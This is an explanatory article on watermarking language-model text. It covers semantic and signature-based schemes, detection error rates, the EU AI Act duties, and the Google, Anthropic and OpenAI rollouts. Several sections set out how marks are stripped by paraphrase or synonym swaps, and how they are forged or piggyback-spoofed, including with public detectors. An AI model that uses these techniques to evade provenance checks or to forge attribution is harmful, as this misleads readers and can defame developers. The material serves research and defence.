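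SIR uses an auxiliary model to compute a vector representing the meaning of the preceding text, and a small trained network turns that vector into a bias for each token in the vocabulary. A reworded context therefore gives nearly the same biases. But two synonyms can still have quite different biases, so replacing a word with a synonym can erase that word's contribution to the watermark.

Schäfer and colleagues use the meaning of both the context and the candidate token. For each new token, their system goes through these steps:

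1. A multilingual embedding model turns the last three tokens into a vector.
2. The system looks up a vector for each of the 32 tokens with the highest logits. These come from a table that the language model already contains.
3. It multiplies the context vector by one secret matrix and the token vectors by another. The key determines both matrices, which bring all the vectors to the same length of *n* numbers while scrambling their directions.
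4. It measures the cosine similarity *c* between the scrambled context and each scrambled token. This is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
5. It converts the similarity into a bias and adds that to the token's logit.

With the study's settings, the bias is

$$b = \lambda \tanh\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{n}\,c\right)$$

The tanh function keeps *b* between −λ and λ, so λ sets the strength of the mark. For unrelated vectors, $\sqrt{n}\,c$ varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A token one standard deviation above zero gets a bias of 0.92 when λ = 2, which multiplies its odds by about 2.5. A token equally far below zero has its odds divided by about 2.5.

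The scrambling removes the link between a token's similarity to the context and whether the word fits, but it keeps similar tokens close to each other. If the vectors for "cold" and the German "kalt" are close together, the two words get similar biases in similar contexts, so a translation can keep part of the mark. The detector adds up the biases of the tokens in the text. It needs the key, the tokenizer, the token table and the embedding model, but doesn't have to run the language model.

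This method works well against simple edits. In a single run at the stronger setting (λ = 2.5), the detector found 85% of marked texts after a program deleted half the words, at a false positive rate of 1%. Ordinary hashing with a window of three would keep only about 6% of its scores after changes on that scale.

The method performed about as well as other semantic watermarks against paraphrase by GPT-4o-mini, detecting 54% of texts, compared with 63% for SIR and 65% for an adaptive watermark that marks only high-entropy steps. It led in translation, detecting 52% of the German texts and 30% of the French. The adaptive watermark detected about 1% of the German texts.

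To test whether giving synonyms similar biases helps the watermark survive, Schäfer and colleagues scrambled the token vectors to remove that similarity. At λ = 2, detection after German translation fell from 44% to 4%, while detection after paraphrasing rose from 35% to 57%. Similar biases for synonyms therefore seem essential for surviving translation, but in this setup they did not help detection after paraphrasing.

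#### How reliable are the translation results?

The thresholds behind these rates came from unmarked English text. Schäfer and colleagues warn that the false positive rate may be different for translations, and their figures suggest that it is. At λ = 2.5 and a nominal false positive rate of 5%, the detector flagged 90% of the marked German translations. If it also flagged only 5% of the unmarked ones, the AUROC would have to be at least 0.86. But their comparison of marked and unmarked text under the same conditions gives an AUROC of 0.76 for German. If the 90% detection rate and the AUROC of 0.76 are both right, the threshold must wrongly flag at least 16% of unmarked German translations.

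The method retains some signal in German, but its 90% detection rate comes with far more false positives than stated. A fair test would use unmarked translations to set a separate threshold for each language.

The translation result also depends on the language model. With the token tables of Gemma-7B and Falcon-7B, the detector caught only 4% and 6% of German texts at a nominal 1% false-positive rate. Detection rose to about 50% when the researchers substituted vectors from Llama's table, which evidently places related English and German words closer together.

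#### What it costs

Generating a text with this watermark took 4.8 seconds, compared with 3.8 without one, because the embedding model has to process a new context for every token. The adaptive watermark took 10 seconds, and a method that discards whole sentences until one has a suitable meaning took 57 seconds.

The stronger setting also lowered quality. When GPT-4o-mini compared marked and unmarked texts, the unmarked ones won more often, by a margin of 11% of all pairs. The margin was 5% at λ = 2 and close to zero for SynthID-Text.

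A pattern that stays the same when words change could also be easier for outsiders to learn. In one test, a program used 2,000 marked texts to try to imitate the watermark. Only 2.5% of its imitations passed the detector, compared with 97% of genuine marked texts. This is encouraging, but the program looked for patterns in exact token sequences. Schäfer and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to recover the secret matrices.

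### PASA and its four groups of words

Ai and He's method, PASA, groups tokens more coarsely by meaning. An embedding model computes a vector for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard clustering program uses these vectors to sort the tokens into four groups. The seed depends on the secret key and the groups of the last three tokens, so replacing a word with another from the same group leaves every seed unchanged.

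The watermark also lies in the choice of group. Suppose that the model's probabilities for the four groups add up to 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%. The system caps each at 40%, which leaves 20% over. It then uses the seed to draw one of five outcomes:

| Outcome | Chance | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 40% | picks a token from group 1 |
| Group 2 | 20% | picks a token from group 2 |
| Group 3 | 15% | picks a token from group 3 |
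| Group 4 | 5% | picks a token from group 4 |
| Overflow | 20% | picks from the groups above the cap, here only group 1 |

Group 1 ends up with 40% plus 20%, which is its original 60% share. Within a group, the system samples tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. Averaged over random seeds, every token keeps its original probability, so PASA is distortion-free in the single-token sense.

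To test a text, the detector repeats each draw and counts how often the outcome matches the group of the token that appears. An overflow never counts as a match. Because of the cap, a token chosen without the key has at most a 40% chance of matching at any step.

Ai and He compared PASA with other watermarks on texts of 200 to 300 tokens. Dipper replaced many words in every test and reordered the text to different degrees. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate. The key-sequence method is from Kuditipudi and colleagues.

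| Watermark | No reordering | Moderate reordering | Heavy reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASA | 59.0% | 56.9% | 53.8% |
| Green list | 47.5% | 36.0% | 31.0% |
| Adaptive watermark | 47.0% | 43.5% | 13.5% |
| Key-sequence method | 40.5% | 29.5% | 11.5% |

PASA loses little when the order changes, though it still misses more than 40% of the texts in every column. The key-sequence method does badly here because it matches a text against a fixed sequence of random numbers, which reordering disrupts. When a program replaced single words without changing the order, the key-sequence method scored higher, at 87% against PASA's 80%. Ai and He didn't test translation.

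PASA's robustness depends on having few seeds. Four groups in three positions allow only 4³, or 64, different windows, whereas a green list seeded on one token has as many possible seeds as there are tokens in the vocabulary. In a 300-token text, each of the 64 windows appears about five times on average, and under a fixed key it produces the same random numbers each time.

The distortion-free guarantee therefore means little for a service that uses one key for months. Ai and He acknowledge that too small a window may make the text less coherent. Having so few seeds could also make the pattern easier to work out, at least for someone who can guess the groups. A longer window would provide more seeds but make the watermark much less robust. When a program replaced half the tokens, widening the window from three tokens to eight cut the detection rate from 72% to 15%.

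PASA's detector also needs more computation, because it runs a second language model, ideally one with the same tokenizer, to estimate the group probabilities at every step. Detection took 0.27 seconds per text, compared with 0.04 seconds for a green-list detector. The detector found only about 88% of unedited marked texts from the chat version of Llama-2-13B, and chat versions are the form in which most people use language models. Chat training makes answers more predictable, which may explain the missed texts.

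### Is there a limit to robustness?

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) distinguish between weak and strong watermarks. A weak watermark has to survive only a specified set of changes, such as a limited number of edits. A strong one has to survive any change that an attacker with realistic computing power could make without seriously lowering the text's quality. They proved that, under stated assumptions, no watermark withstands an adversary who can keep rewriting a text while preserving its quality. This holds even if the key is secret and the adversary doesn't know which watermark the developer used.

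Here, a rewritten essay counts as equal in quality if it would earn the same grade, even if it makes different points. The adversary's task is therefore easier than paraphrasing, which has to preserve meaning, and the theorem applies to semantic watermarks too.

One assumption is that the adversary can judge quality reliably. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking a text is easier than writing one, so a model able to write good answers should also be able to grade them. The other assumption is rapid mixing, which means that small, harmless changes can quickly lead from the original to a wide range of equally good texts, until the result no longer depends on the starting point.

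Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, dispute both. To test for mixing, they took two answers to the same prompt, made up to 1,000 successive changes to one of them, and had a language model identify which answer the result came from. Llama-3.1-70B was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests. Stronger models solved the rest, so the study reports a success rate of 100%. That figure is generous because the stronger models were tested only on the cases Llama had failed, but even 98.8% is far above the 50% that complete mixing would give.

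This is good evidence that the texts had not mixed, but weaker evidence that their watermarks had survived, because a text can lose the pattern in its tokens and still keep a recognisable topic and structure.

Harel-Canada and colleagues compared automatic judges of text quality with 795 human verdicts on edited texts. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, reached an F1 score of 77%, and its errors add up over hundreds of changes. The researchers' attempts to remove three watermarks, including a green list, succeeded in 26% of cases on average, but in only about 10% after people checked whether the texts had kept their quality.

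Zhang and colleagues reported more success in 2023. In their experiments, the average z-score of a green-list watermark on Llama 2 7B fell from 6.2 to 1.6, and GPT-4 rated the quality of the texts only slightly lower. But GPT-4 compared only texts from which the mark had been removed, and no human readers checked its ratings. The later study used human judgments and longer texts from a stronger model, so it better indicates how often such attempts worked in 2025. It can't refute the theorem, which concerns what is possible if the assumptions hold. Better models should also be better judges of quality, as Zhang and colleagues predicted.

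For ordinary users, the theorem matters less than plain paraphrasing. After GPT-4o-mini rewrote each of Schäfer and colleagues' 200-token texts once, without quality checks, the green-list detector missed 80% of them. Harel-Canada and colleagues also point out that someone with an unmarked model as good as the marked one doesn't need to remove the mark, because they could generate the text with the unmarked model instead.

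## What does a positive result prove, and can a mark be forged?

Researchers measure detection rates on texts whose origin they already know, but a teacher or an editor has to work out where a flagged text came from, often with no other evidence.

A positive result supports the claim that the tokens match the pattern of one secret key more closely than they would if the writer had chosen words independently of that key. The usual explanation is that a model using the key generated many of the words. The result doesn't show whose ideas the text contains, whether using the model broke any rule, or whether someone has altered the text since.

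### Polished, translated and quoted text

A watermark attaches only to words the model chooses. According to Anthropic, a text in which Claude corrected only grammar and punctuation may contain too few of Claude's choices for the watermark to be detected, while a translation by Claude is watermarked because Claude chose every word. An article that a scholar writes in Korean and has Claude translate will therefore be watermarked, but an essay that a student writes in their own words will not be, even if the argument came from Claude.

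Press officers who use Claude to tidy up or translate their own press releases could also end up with marked documents, as Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out. *Watermarks are not the solution* (Earp et al., 2026) argues that even a flawless detector might be a poor guide to how much a person contributed intellectually. The translated article and the student's essay show that a correct detector result can fail to reflect that contribution.

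An article can also test positive because it quotes a chatbot, as when a journalist reprints a long answer to criticise it. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (2025) develops ways to estimate how much of a document is marked, which helps in such cases. But the marked share can differ from the share that the model wrote. With a seed window of four tokens, changing one token can spoil five scores, so changing a tenth of the tokens in a model's answer can make it look only half marked. A document that a person and a model wrote in equal parts could give the same estimate.

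Xiang Li, first author of the paper on OpenAI's watermark textGrain, describes the same limit in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an article in the newspaper China Science Daily. Li regards a detected mark as a lead for further checking that can't by itself show how much of a passage a person wrote.

### How often is a flag right?

Suppose someone tests 10,000 passages with a detector that catches 80% of watermarked passages and wrongly flags 1% of unwatermarked ones. These are roughly the figures 樊 reports for textGrain on 200-token passages about psychology. How many of the flags are correct depends on how many of the 10,000 passages were watermarked.

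| Share of passages marked | Marked passages flagged | Unmarked passages flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 90% |
| 1% | 80 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 8 of 10 | 100 of 9,990 | 7% |

The detector is the same in every row. When marked passages are rare, even a small error rate on the many unmarked ones produces more flags than the marked ones do. Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

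$$\text{odds after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{detection rate}}{\text{false positive rate}}$$

Here, a flag multiplies the odds by 80. If 1% of passages are marked, the odds rise from 1:99 to 80:99, which is a probability of 45%. A stricter detector that finds only half of the marked passages but wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 unmarked ones would multiply the odds by 5,000. In the same collection, it would flag about 50 marked passages and one unmarked one, so about 98% of its flags would be correct. For accusations, a low false positive rate therefore matters more than a high detection rate. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* likewise says that even a 1% false positive rate is probably too high for education or spam filtering.

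These percentages are averages over all flagged passages. A text far above the threshold is much more likely to be marked than one that barely passes, so a reported p-value is more useful than a simple "yes". The starting odds also vary by case, and are higher for an essay a teacher already had reason to doubt than for one picked at random.

### Testing many passages or many keys

Every additional test is another chance of a false positive. If a teacher splits a thesis that a student wrote without AI into 20 passages and tests each one at a false positive rate of 1%, the chance of at least one flag is about 18%, assuming the tests are independent. Testing the whole thesis once avoids this. To test passages separately and keep the overall rate at about 1%, the teacher can divide that rate by the number of tests, which allows 0.05% per passage.

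Trying many keys has the same effect. A company could give each customer a separate key to trace a text to a person. With 10,000 customers and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 per key, an unmarked text would match at least one customer's key about 10% of the time. To bring the overall rate back to 1 in 100,000, the company would have to lower the rate per key to 1 in a billion. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) shows that false positives multiply as the number of keys grows or the texts get shorter, if the company still catches the same share of marked texts.

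Fernandez and colleagues separate this error from a false accusation, in which the detector correctly finds a mark but picks the wrong customer. They simulated 1,000 users who each generated 100 marked texts. The threshold was so strict that no flagged text was traced to the wrong user, but the detector identified fewer of the right users as the number of possible users grew. Claude's watermark avoids this problem because it contains no information about users. However, a teacher who tries ten companies' detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, faces a combined rate of almost 10%.

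### Why a negative result proves little

If 10% of passages are marked and the detector finds 80% of those, about 2% of the unflagged passages are marked. This assumes that nobody has edited the text. 樊 reports that replacing 10% of the words with synonyms lowered textGrain's detection rate for 400-token texts from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% lowered it to 17%. At that rate, a negative result lowers the probability of a mark only from 10% to 8.5%.

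An unmarked text can still be machine-written. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the text may be too short, may have been edited, or may come from another company's model or a Claude model that didn't yet support marking. Some older Claude models may also fail to mark text reliably when a developer changes the sampling settings. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* adds that a person could replace a few words with synonyms, contribute nothing else, and still pass the test.

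### Forgery

All these error rates assume that the writer of an unmarked text knew nothing about the key. In forgery, or spoofing, someone tries to violate that assumption to produce a false positive. The forger may write a new text that the detector identifies as marked, so that a defamatory article seems to come from a particular company's model. Or the forger may change the meaning of a genuine marked answer, which is called piggyback spoofing.

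Piggyback spoofing is easier because the text already contains the mark. For example, suppose a 200-token answer about a medicine has 140 green tokens, with γ = 0.5 and a seed window of four. If someone deletes the "not" from "do not take with alcohol", one token's score is removed and the next four are scored with different seeds, so the z-score falls from 5.7 to about 5.5. The text is still easily detected as watermarked, and the company appears to have given dangerous advice.

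Designers can't fix this problem just by making the watermark stronger. A watermark that survives a student's attempts to hide it also survives a malicious edit, because the detector has no information about why the tokens were changed. *DualGuard* (2025) describes the resulting task as attribution, which means finding out whether harmful content came from the model or from later tampering.

### Signatures that tolerate small changes

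*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) defines what a watermark must guarantee before a positive result can identify the source. Earlier schemes generally offer soundness, meaning that text written independently of the keys is very unlikely to trigger the detector. This guarantee protects a person who has never seen the model's output, but it doesn't cover a forger who has studied marked answers or an honest writer who has read many of them and reworked them heavily.

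Unforgeability is a stronger guarantee. The attacker may request as many marked answers as they like and may also use the detector. Even so, they must be unable, with realistic computing power, to produce a text that passes the test but is far from every answer they received. Combined with robustness, this gives

$$\text{Ver}(\zeta) = 1 \iff \Phi(\zeta, y) = 1 \text{ for some answer } y$$

Here $\zeta$ is the attacker's text, Ver is the detector, and Φ is a rule that returns 1 when two texts count as close. Robustness means every text close to a genuine answer passes, and unforgeability means no other text does. The guarantee allows a negligible chance of failure.

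An ordinary digital signature is a short code that the signer computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. It is unforgeable but not robust, because any change to the signed text makes the signature invalid.

Lin and colleagues replace the ordinary signature with a robust one. It relies on a property-preserving hash, a compressed version of a text that still allows a program to tell whether two texts are close. The system writes an answer in blocks of equal length:

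1. The model writes the first block as usual.
2. The system computes the block's property-preserving hash and signs that hash with an ordinary digital signature.
3. It hides the hash and the signature in the word choices of the next block, using an existing watermark that can carry a message and tolerate some changes.
4. It signs the new block in the same way and continues, so that each block carries the signature of the one before it.

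The detector extracts the hidden hash and signature from each block. It checks that the signature is valid for the hash, then uses the hash to check that the preceding block is close to the one the system signed. A forger can't sign a new hash without the secret key or reuse an old one with unrelated text.

With a suitable hash, the detector can also reconstruct the original wording of the signed block. This helps expose piggyback spoofing, which unforgeability alone doesn't stop. If someone changes "safe" to "fatal", the text is still close enough to the original to pass, but an investigator who can recover the original will see the change. A teacher could also use this to see which passage a student started from.

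The proposal contains definitions and proofs but no experiments. It measures closeness by counting the positions at which bits differ, so inserting one word near the start shifts everything after it and can destroy the match. There is no place to embed the last block's signature, so that block is unprotected. Hiding a signature also takes a lot of unpredictable text, which makes the method poorly suited to short or factual answers. The version with a public detector tolerates a smaller share of changes than the one with a secret detector. Lin and colleagues think signatures that tolerate insertions and deletions are achievable.

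### A robust mark and a fragile mark together

Tests of Bileve, an earlier signature scheme, suggest that exact codes are hard to carry in text. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* reports that Bileve's signature check failed on 91% of unaltered texts. Bileve signs token numbers, and the detector may get different tokens when it splits the finished text again. Bileve's text also had about six times the perplexity of text from the paper's own scheme, Cocktail.

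Cocktail, published in August 2026, places two statistical marks in every token instead of using signatures. It uses the tournament from SynthID-Text with two independent keys. Some of the 30 rounds carry a robust mark, whose seed depends on one preceding token. The others carry a fragile mark, whose seed depends on all the preceding text. Changing a word affects only a couple of the robust scores but spoils every fragile score from that point on.

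The detector computes a z-score for the robust mark and another for the fragile mark. It returns "No-Watermark" if the robust score is below its threshold, "Intact" if both scores are high, and "Tampered" if the robust score is high but the fragile score is low. Forged text that imitates only the robust mark is also labeled "Tampered", because the fragile pattern is much harder to learn.

Before computing both seeds from a text, the system removes invisible characters, makes the spacing uniform and replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets. In a test that swapped 30% of eligible letters for look-alikes, the detector recognised every text as marked and falsely reported tampering in 1%. Without these steps, it recognised only 34% as marked.

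The table gives results for news text from Llama-3.2-1B. The detector should still count a paraphrase as marked, but it should report tampering when a program reverses the text's sentiment or replaces 5 to 10% of its tokens. Each test allows 1% false positives.

| Watermark (robust to fragile rounds) | Paraphrase still recognised | Reversed sentiment reported | Replaced tokens reported |
|---|---|---|---|
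| SynthID-Text | 91% | 8% | 10% |
| Cocktail, 1:1 | 82% | 99% | 99% |
| Cocktail, 2:1 | 88% | 98% | 91% |
| Cocktail, 4:1 | 92% | 97% | 90% |

Across two small models and two kinds of text, Cocktail flagged between 89.5% and 100% of the tampered texts, far more than any single-mark watermark did. Giving the robust mark more rounds helped it survive paraphrase but slightly reduced tamper detection. The fragile window has to be long, however. The detector caught only 7% of the altered texts with a 40-character window, compared with 88% with a 200-character window.

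"Tampered" means only that the text differs from what the model wrote. Correcting a typo near the beginning can produce this result as easily as deleting "not". A word-for-word quotation that starts in the middle of an answer may also look tampered with, because it lacks the earlier text on which the fragile seeds depend. But a change in the last sentence affects only a few scores and can go unnoticed. The paper suggests scoring the end of a text separately but leaves this to later work.

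### Should the detector be secret?

Companies currently keep the keys to their text detectors and let only approved organisations use them. This makes forgery harder, but outsiders have to trust the company's answer, even when the company has an interest in the outcome. They may also have to send it a confidential document. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) points out that a result is impossible to check if the key is secret, but publishing the key helps people remove the mark. In a green-list scheme, publishing the key would also let anyone write marked text. *DHMark* (2026) therefore distinguishes public detection, in which anyone can run the test, from public verifiability, in which anyone can check the evidence but only authorised parties can create it.

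Cryptography can make a secret detector's answer checkable. PVMark attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the company ran the detector correctly but doesn't reveal the key. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the text private. Before use, the company publishes a signed record that commits it to one key and one statistical test. The person checking a text disguises each token and its context and sends only the disguised values. The company applies its key to them and returns the results with a proof that it used the key it committed to. The person then removes the disguise, sees which tokens are green and calculates the p-value. The company can refuse to answer, but it can't pass off a false result.

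VOW detected 99.4% of marked 200-token texts and wrongly flagged six out of a million unmarked ones, fewer than the ten its threshold allowed. But a positive result can be correctly calculated and still point to the wrong source. Luan and colleagues state that it supports the claimed origin only if nobody has used the key outside the declared system or used the detector to help build the text.

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a fully public detector would help attackers, using two kinds of watermark and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Paraphrasing removed the mark from 70 to 95% of texts without access to a detector, and from 81 to 99% when attackers could use one that answered only yes or no. Forgery with yes-or-no answers succeeded at most about 1% of the time, but with a score for every token it succeeded up to 79%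 of the time. Like token scores, p-values help honest readers judge a result, but publishing them is nearly as risky because attackers can use them to estimate the token scores.

As a compromise, Milis and colleagues propose splitting the watermark between two keys, with one chosen at random for each token. A public detector uses one key, while the company tests with both. In genuine text, the scores under the two keys differ only by chance. Adjusting a text to satisfy the public detector shifts the public score much more than the private one, and the company can test for that gap.

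The defence caught most simple forgeries, but attackers who kept the gap small did better. In the worst case, about 45% of their forgeries passed both of the company's tests. Milis and colleagues call the remaining risk "real but bounded", though a company falsely blamed for a defamatory text might consider that rate too high. The 45% figure applies to a detector that reveals detailed scores. The researchers expect a real public detector to answer only yes or no, and suggest limiting how many queries each user can make.

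## Which companies watermark their text now, and what does EU law require?

By December 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had introduced watermarks for at least some of the text their models write. Google began voluntarily in 2024. Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026 and OpenAI in October, both citing Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act as the reason.

### What Article 50(2) requires

The article applies to providers, the companies that develop an AI system and offer it under their own name. If the system generates text, images, audio or video, the provider must give its output a machine-readable mark and make it detectable as artificial. The provider's method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may also take account of costs, the state of the art and the limits of each type of content. These qualifications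 give providers a lot of leeway with text, because a thorough paraphrase weakens or removes every text watermark that researchers have tried.

The Act doesn't require anyone to use a watermark. Its preamble also lists metadata, cryptographic proof of origin, logs and fingerprints as possible methods. Metadata is useless for a chat answer that someone will copy and paste, which is why providers turned to watermarks.

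The duty does not apply where a system only assists with standard editing, or where it doesn't substantially change the user's input or its meaning. Uses that the law authorises to detect or prosecute crime are also exempt. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026) points out that the Act doesn't define an assistive purpose for the editing exception, and suggests that it may cover standard edits and grammar corrections to text a person wrote. Translation is harder to classify, since it replaces every word but should keep the meaning.

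Article 50(2) took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply (Vaughan, 2026). ChatGPT, Codex (OpenAI's programming tool) and the older Claude models all benefited from this delay, which has now ended.

Deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems professionally, have a separate duty to tell readers when they publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This is a visible notice for readers, whereas Article 50(2) concerns a mark that software can detect. A newspaper could therefore publish an unlabelled article written entirely by Claude if an editor had checked it and the paper took responsibility, though the article would still contain Claude's watermark. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, ordinary marketing and letters to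 individual clients don't automatically count as matters of public interest.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission published a Code of Practice on 10 June 2026 to help companies comply. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), one section covers marking by providers and the other covers visible labels by deployers. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign still has to mark its output in some way under Article 50(2).

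By Anthropic's count, about 190 organisations had signed by August. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that agreed to the rules. It also reports an exception for very short text. Article 50(2) doesn't include one, but it makes technical sense.

For text, the Code's most practical addition is access to detectors, because a company could otherwise mark all its text and be the only one able to find the marks. Anthropic lists the groups it serves under its commitments: regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups in the EU.

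### The Commission's study

In May 2026 the Commission also published Puccetti's study of methods for marking and detecting text. Puccetti, a researcher at Italy's National Research Council, wrote it as an independent expert, so its conclusions are not official policy. The manuscript dates from January, before Anthropic and OpenAI announced their systems.

Puccetti compares watermarks, metadata, logging, detection without a mark, and structural marking. None meets all of the Act's requirements. Methods that survive heavy editing can be forged, while signed metadata and other methods that resist forgery are easy to strip out. Combining a watermark with signed metadata helps, but an attacker can still delete the metadata and then edit the marked words.

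A method is interoperable only if providers agree on it. OpenAI has since adopted Google's SynthID for its images, but each of the three companies has its own key and detector for text.

Puccetti recommends different methods for different uses:

| Use | Recommended methods |
|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | Watermarks and metadata, possibly with logs and detection without a mark |
| Assistants for a particular product | Watermarks, possibly with detection without a mark |
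| Sensitive documents, such as medical reports | Metadata |
| Models with published weights | Structural marking |

Because there is no common standard, Puccetti proposes a central verifier run by a trusted authority. A reader would submit a text to a public website, which would look for signed metadata and, if it found none, pass the text to each participating company's detector. In a less demanding version, several trusted third parties would offer the same service. With either version, a teacher would not have to apply to each company separately. But the verifier would need a stricter detection threshold than a single company does.

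For telling readers about AI text, Puccetti suggests something like the cookie banners on websites, and admits that this would burden users considerably.

The study concludes that current methods are effective, robust and reliable apart from a few weaknesses. This is more favourable than its own analysis, which finds that watermarks can be robust only if they are also forgeable. The later tests of paraphrase and translation don't support that conclusion either.

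### Google

Google switched on SynthID-Text for Gemini two years before the EU law applied, after testing it on about 20 million responses. Google now watermarks most of the text its AI systems generate, according to Information Age.

Google has also released its text watermarking code in a version that works with Hugging Face's widely used software library, as InfoQ (2026) reports. Other developers can use it to mark their models' text with their own keys. They can't use it to test for Gemini's mark, because that requires Google's key. In May 2025, Google announced a portal for that test, called SynthID Detector. It began with early testers and a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers.

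### Anthropic

Anthropic announced its watermarking plans on a help page on 10 August 2026, and the news spread the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026). Barnes & Thornburg took the use of a help page, rather than a product announcement, as a sign that Anthropic saw the watermark as a legal obligation. A longer explanation followed on 14 August.

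Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, the tournament method that preserves the model's probabilities on average. The mark contains nothing about the user, their organisation or the conversation. It appears in text from supported models in every Claude product, and when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Users cannot turn it off.

Only EU law requires the watermark, but Anthropic applies it worldwide because the company doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. A worldwide watermark also helps European readers check text that someone generated in Brazil or the United States.

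Every Claude model launched since 2 August has had the mark from the start. Anthropic then added it to older models, and by early December its list contained 19 models, going back to Claude Opus 3 from 2024. For six of the older ones, the mark is reliable only if developers leave the sampling settings at their defaults.

Neither of Anthropic's two explanations gives a detection rate or a false positive rate. Google's *Nature* paper doesn't supply these rates, because its results come from other models.

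### OpenAI

OpenAI took longer. According to Information Age, it had withdrawn an early detector of AI text in 2023 because of its low accuracy, and had developed a text watermark but reportedly held it back because people could get around it. Aaronson puts more weight on the fear that customers would leave for a competitor without a watermark. A law that binds every provider removes much of that fear, at least within the EU.

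In 2026 OpenAI started with media that are easier to mark than text, adding SynthID watermarks to images in May and to audio in July (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). It introduced its text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarks and their detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

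*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, over the weeks after the announcement, OpenAI would roll out watermarks in eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex for EU users on every plan. ChatGPT's text would remain unmarked by default elsewhere. Companies that use OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) could turn on the watermark for some models anywhere in the world, but it would be off by default. OpenAI was also working with cloud companies to offer the watermark through their services.

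A business that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's models and offers it in the EU under its own name may count as a provider itself. Under OpenAI's plan, it has to decide whether to turn the watermark on. If it built on Claude instead, it would get the watermark automatically, but Anthropic still advises companies to work out for themselves what Article 50 requires of their products.

### How textGrain limits the loss of randomness

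Under Aaronson's rule, repeating a prompt produces the same answer. textGrain leaves some of the choice to chance and lets the developer set how much. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe the method, which goes through these steps for each token:

1. The system uses the key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into blocks. It adds up the model's probabilities within each block.
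2. It generates a table of keyed random numbers, with a row for each block and a set number of columns.
3. For each column, it shifts probability towards the blocks with high numbers. The shifts have to cancel out across the columns, so that every block keeps its original probability on average.
4. It picks one column, with an equal chance for each, and draws a block using that column's probabilities.
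5. It draws a token from the block in proportion to the model's own probabilities.

The developer limits the shift in step 3 with an entropy budget, β, a number between 0 and 1:

$$H(P) - \bar{H}(Q) \le \beta\, H(P)$$

Here $H(P)$ is the entropy of the model's original distribution, and $\bar{H}(Q)$ is the entropy that remains once the column is known, averaged over the columns. With β = 0.1, the watermark may use up at most a tenth of the randomness in each choice.

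Xiang Li, first author of OpenAI's technical report, gave 樊 a simplified example. A model completing "The weather today is very" gives "warm" and "cold" a 50% chance each. Half of the keys raise "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average is still 50%. The original choice has 1 bit of entropy and a 70–30 choice has 0.88 bits, so the watermark uses 12% of the randomness. Aaronson's rule would use all of it.

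To test a text, the detector looks up the random number for each token's block and column. It converts each number to a value *Y* between 0 and 1 and adds up $-\ln(1-Y)$ over the text, the same sum that Aaronson's detector uses.

### How well it works

OpenAI reported that, at a target false positive rate of 1%, its detector caught about 80% of watermarked psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens. Rates for mathematics were "substantially lower". OpenAI also said textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures for that comparison, Rijo notes.

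Editing lowers detection rates far more than these figures suggest. When OpenAI replaced words with synonyms in 400-token texts, detection fell about as much as expected from scattered edits to any watermark seeded on a few preceding tokens. The table compares the measured rates with rough predictions, which assume normally distributed scores and random replacements. Each prediction starts from the 92% detection rate that OpenAI measured before replacing any words.

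| Share of words replaced | Measured by OpenAI | Predicted, window of 2 tokens | Predicted, window of 3 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 65% | 55% |
| 25% | 17% | 23% | 13% |

On the same assumptions, a text with a quarter of its words replaced would need to be about seven times as long, or about 3,000 tokens, for detection to return to 92%. The true length is probably greater, because extra length seems to help less than these assumptions imply. Going from 200 to 400 tokens should have raised detection from 80% to about 98%, but OpenAI measured 95%, presumably because some passages contain much less signal than others.

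Li told 樊 that the method works in principle for any language, but that settings tuned on English can't simply be transferred to Chinese. The EU has 24 official languages, and a good result in English is weak evidence of how often the detector would find watermarks in Finnish or Greek.

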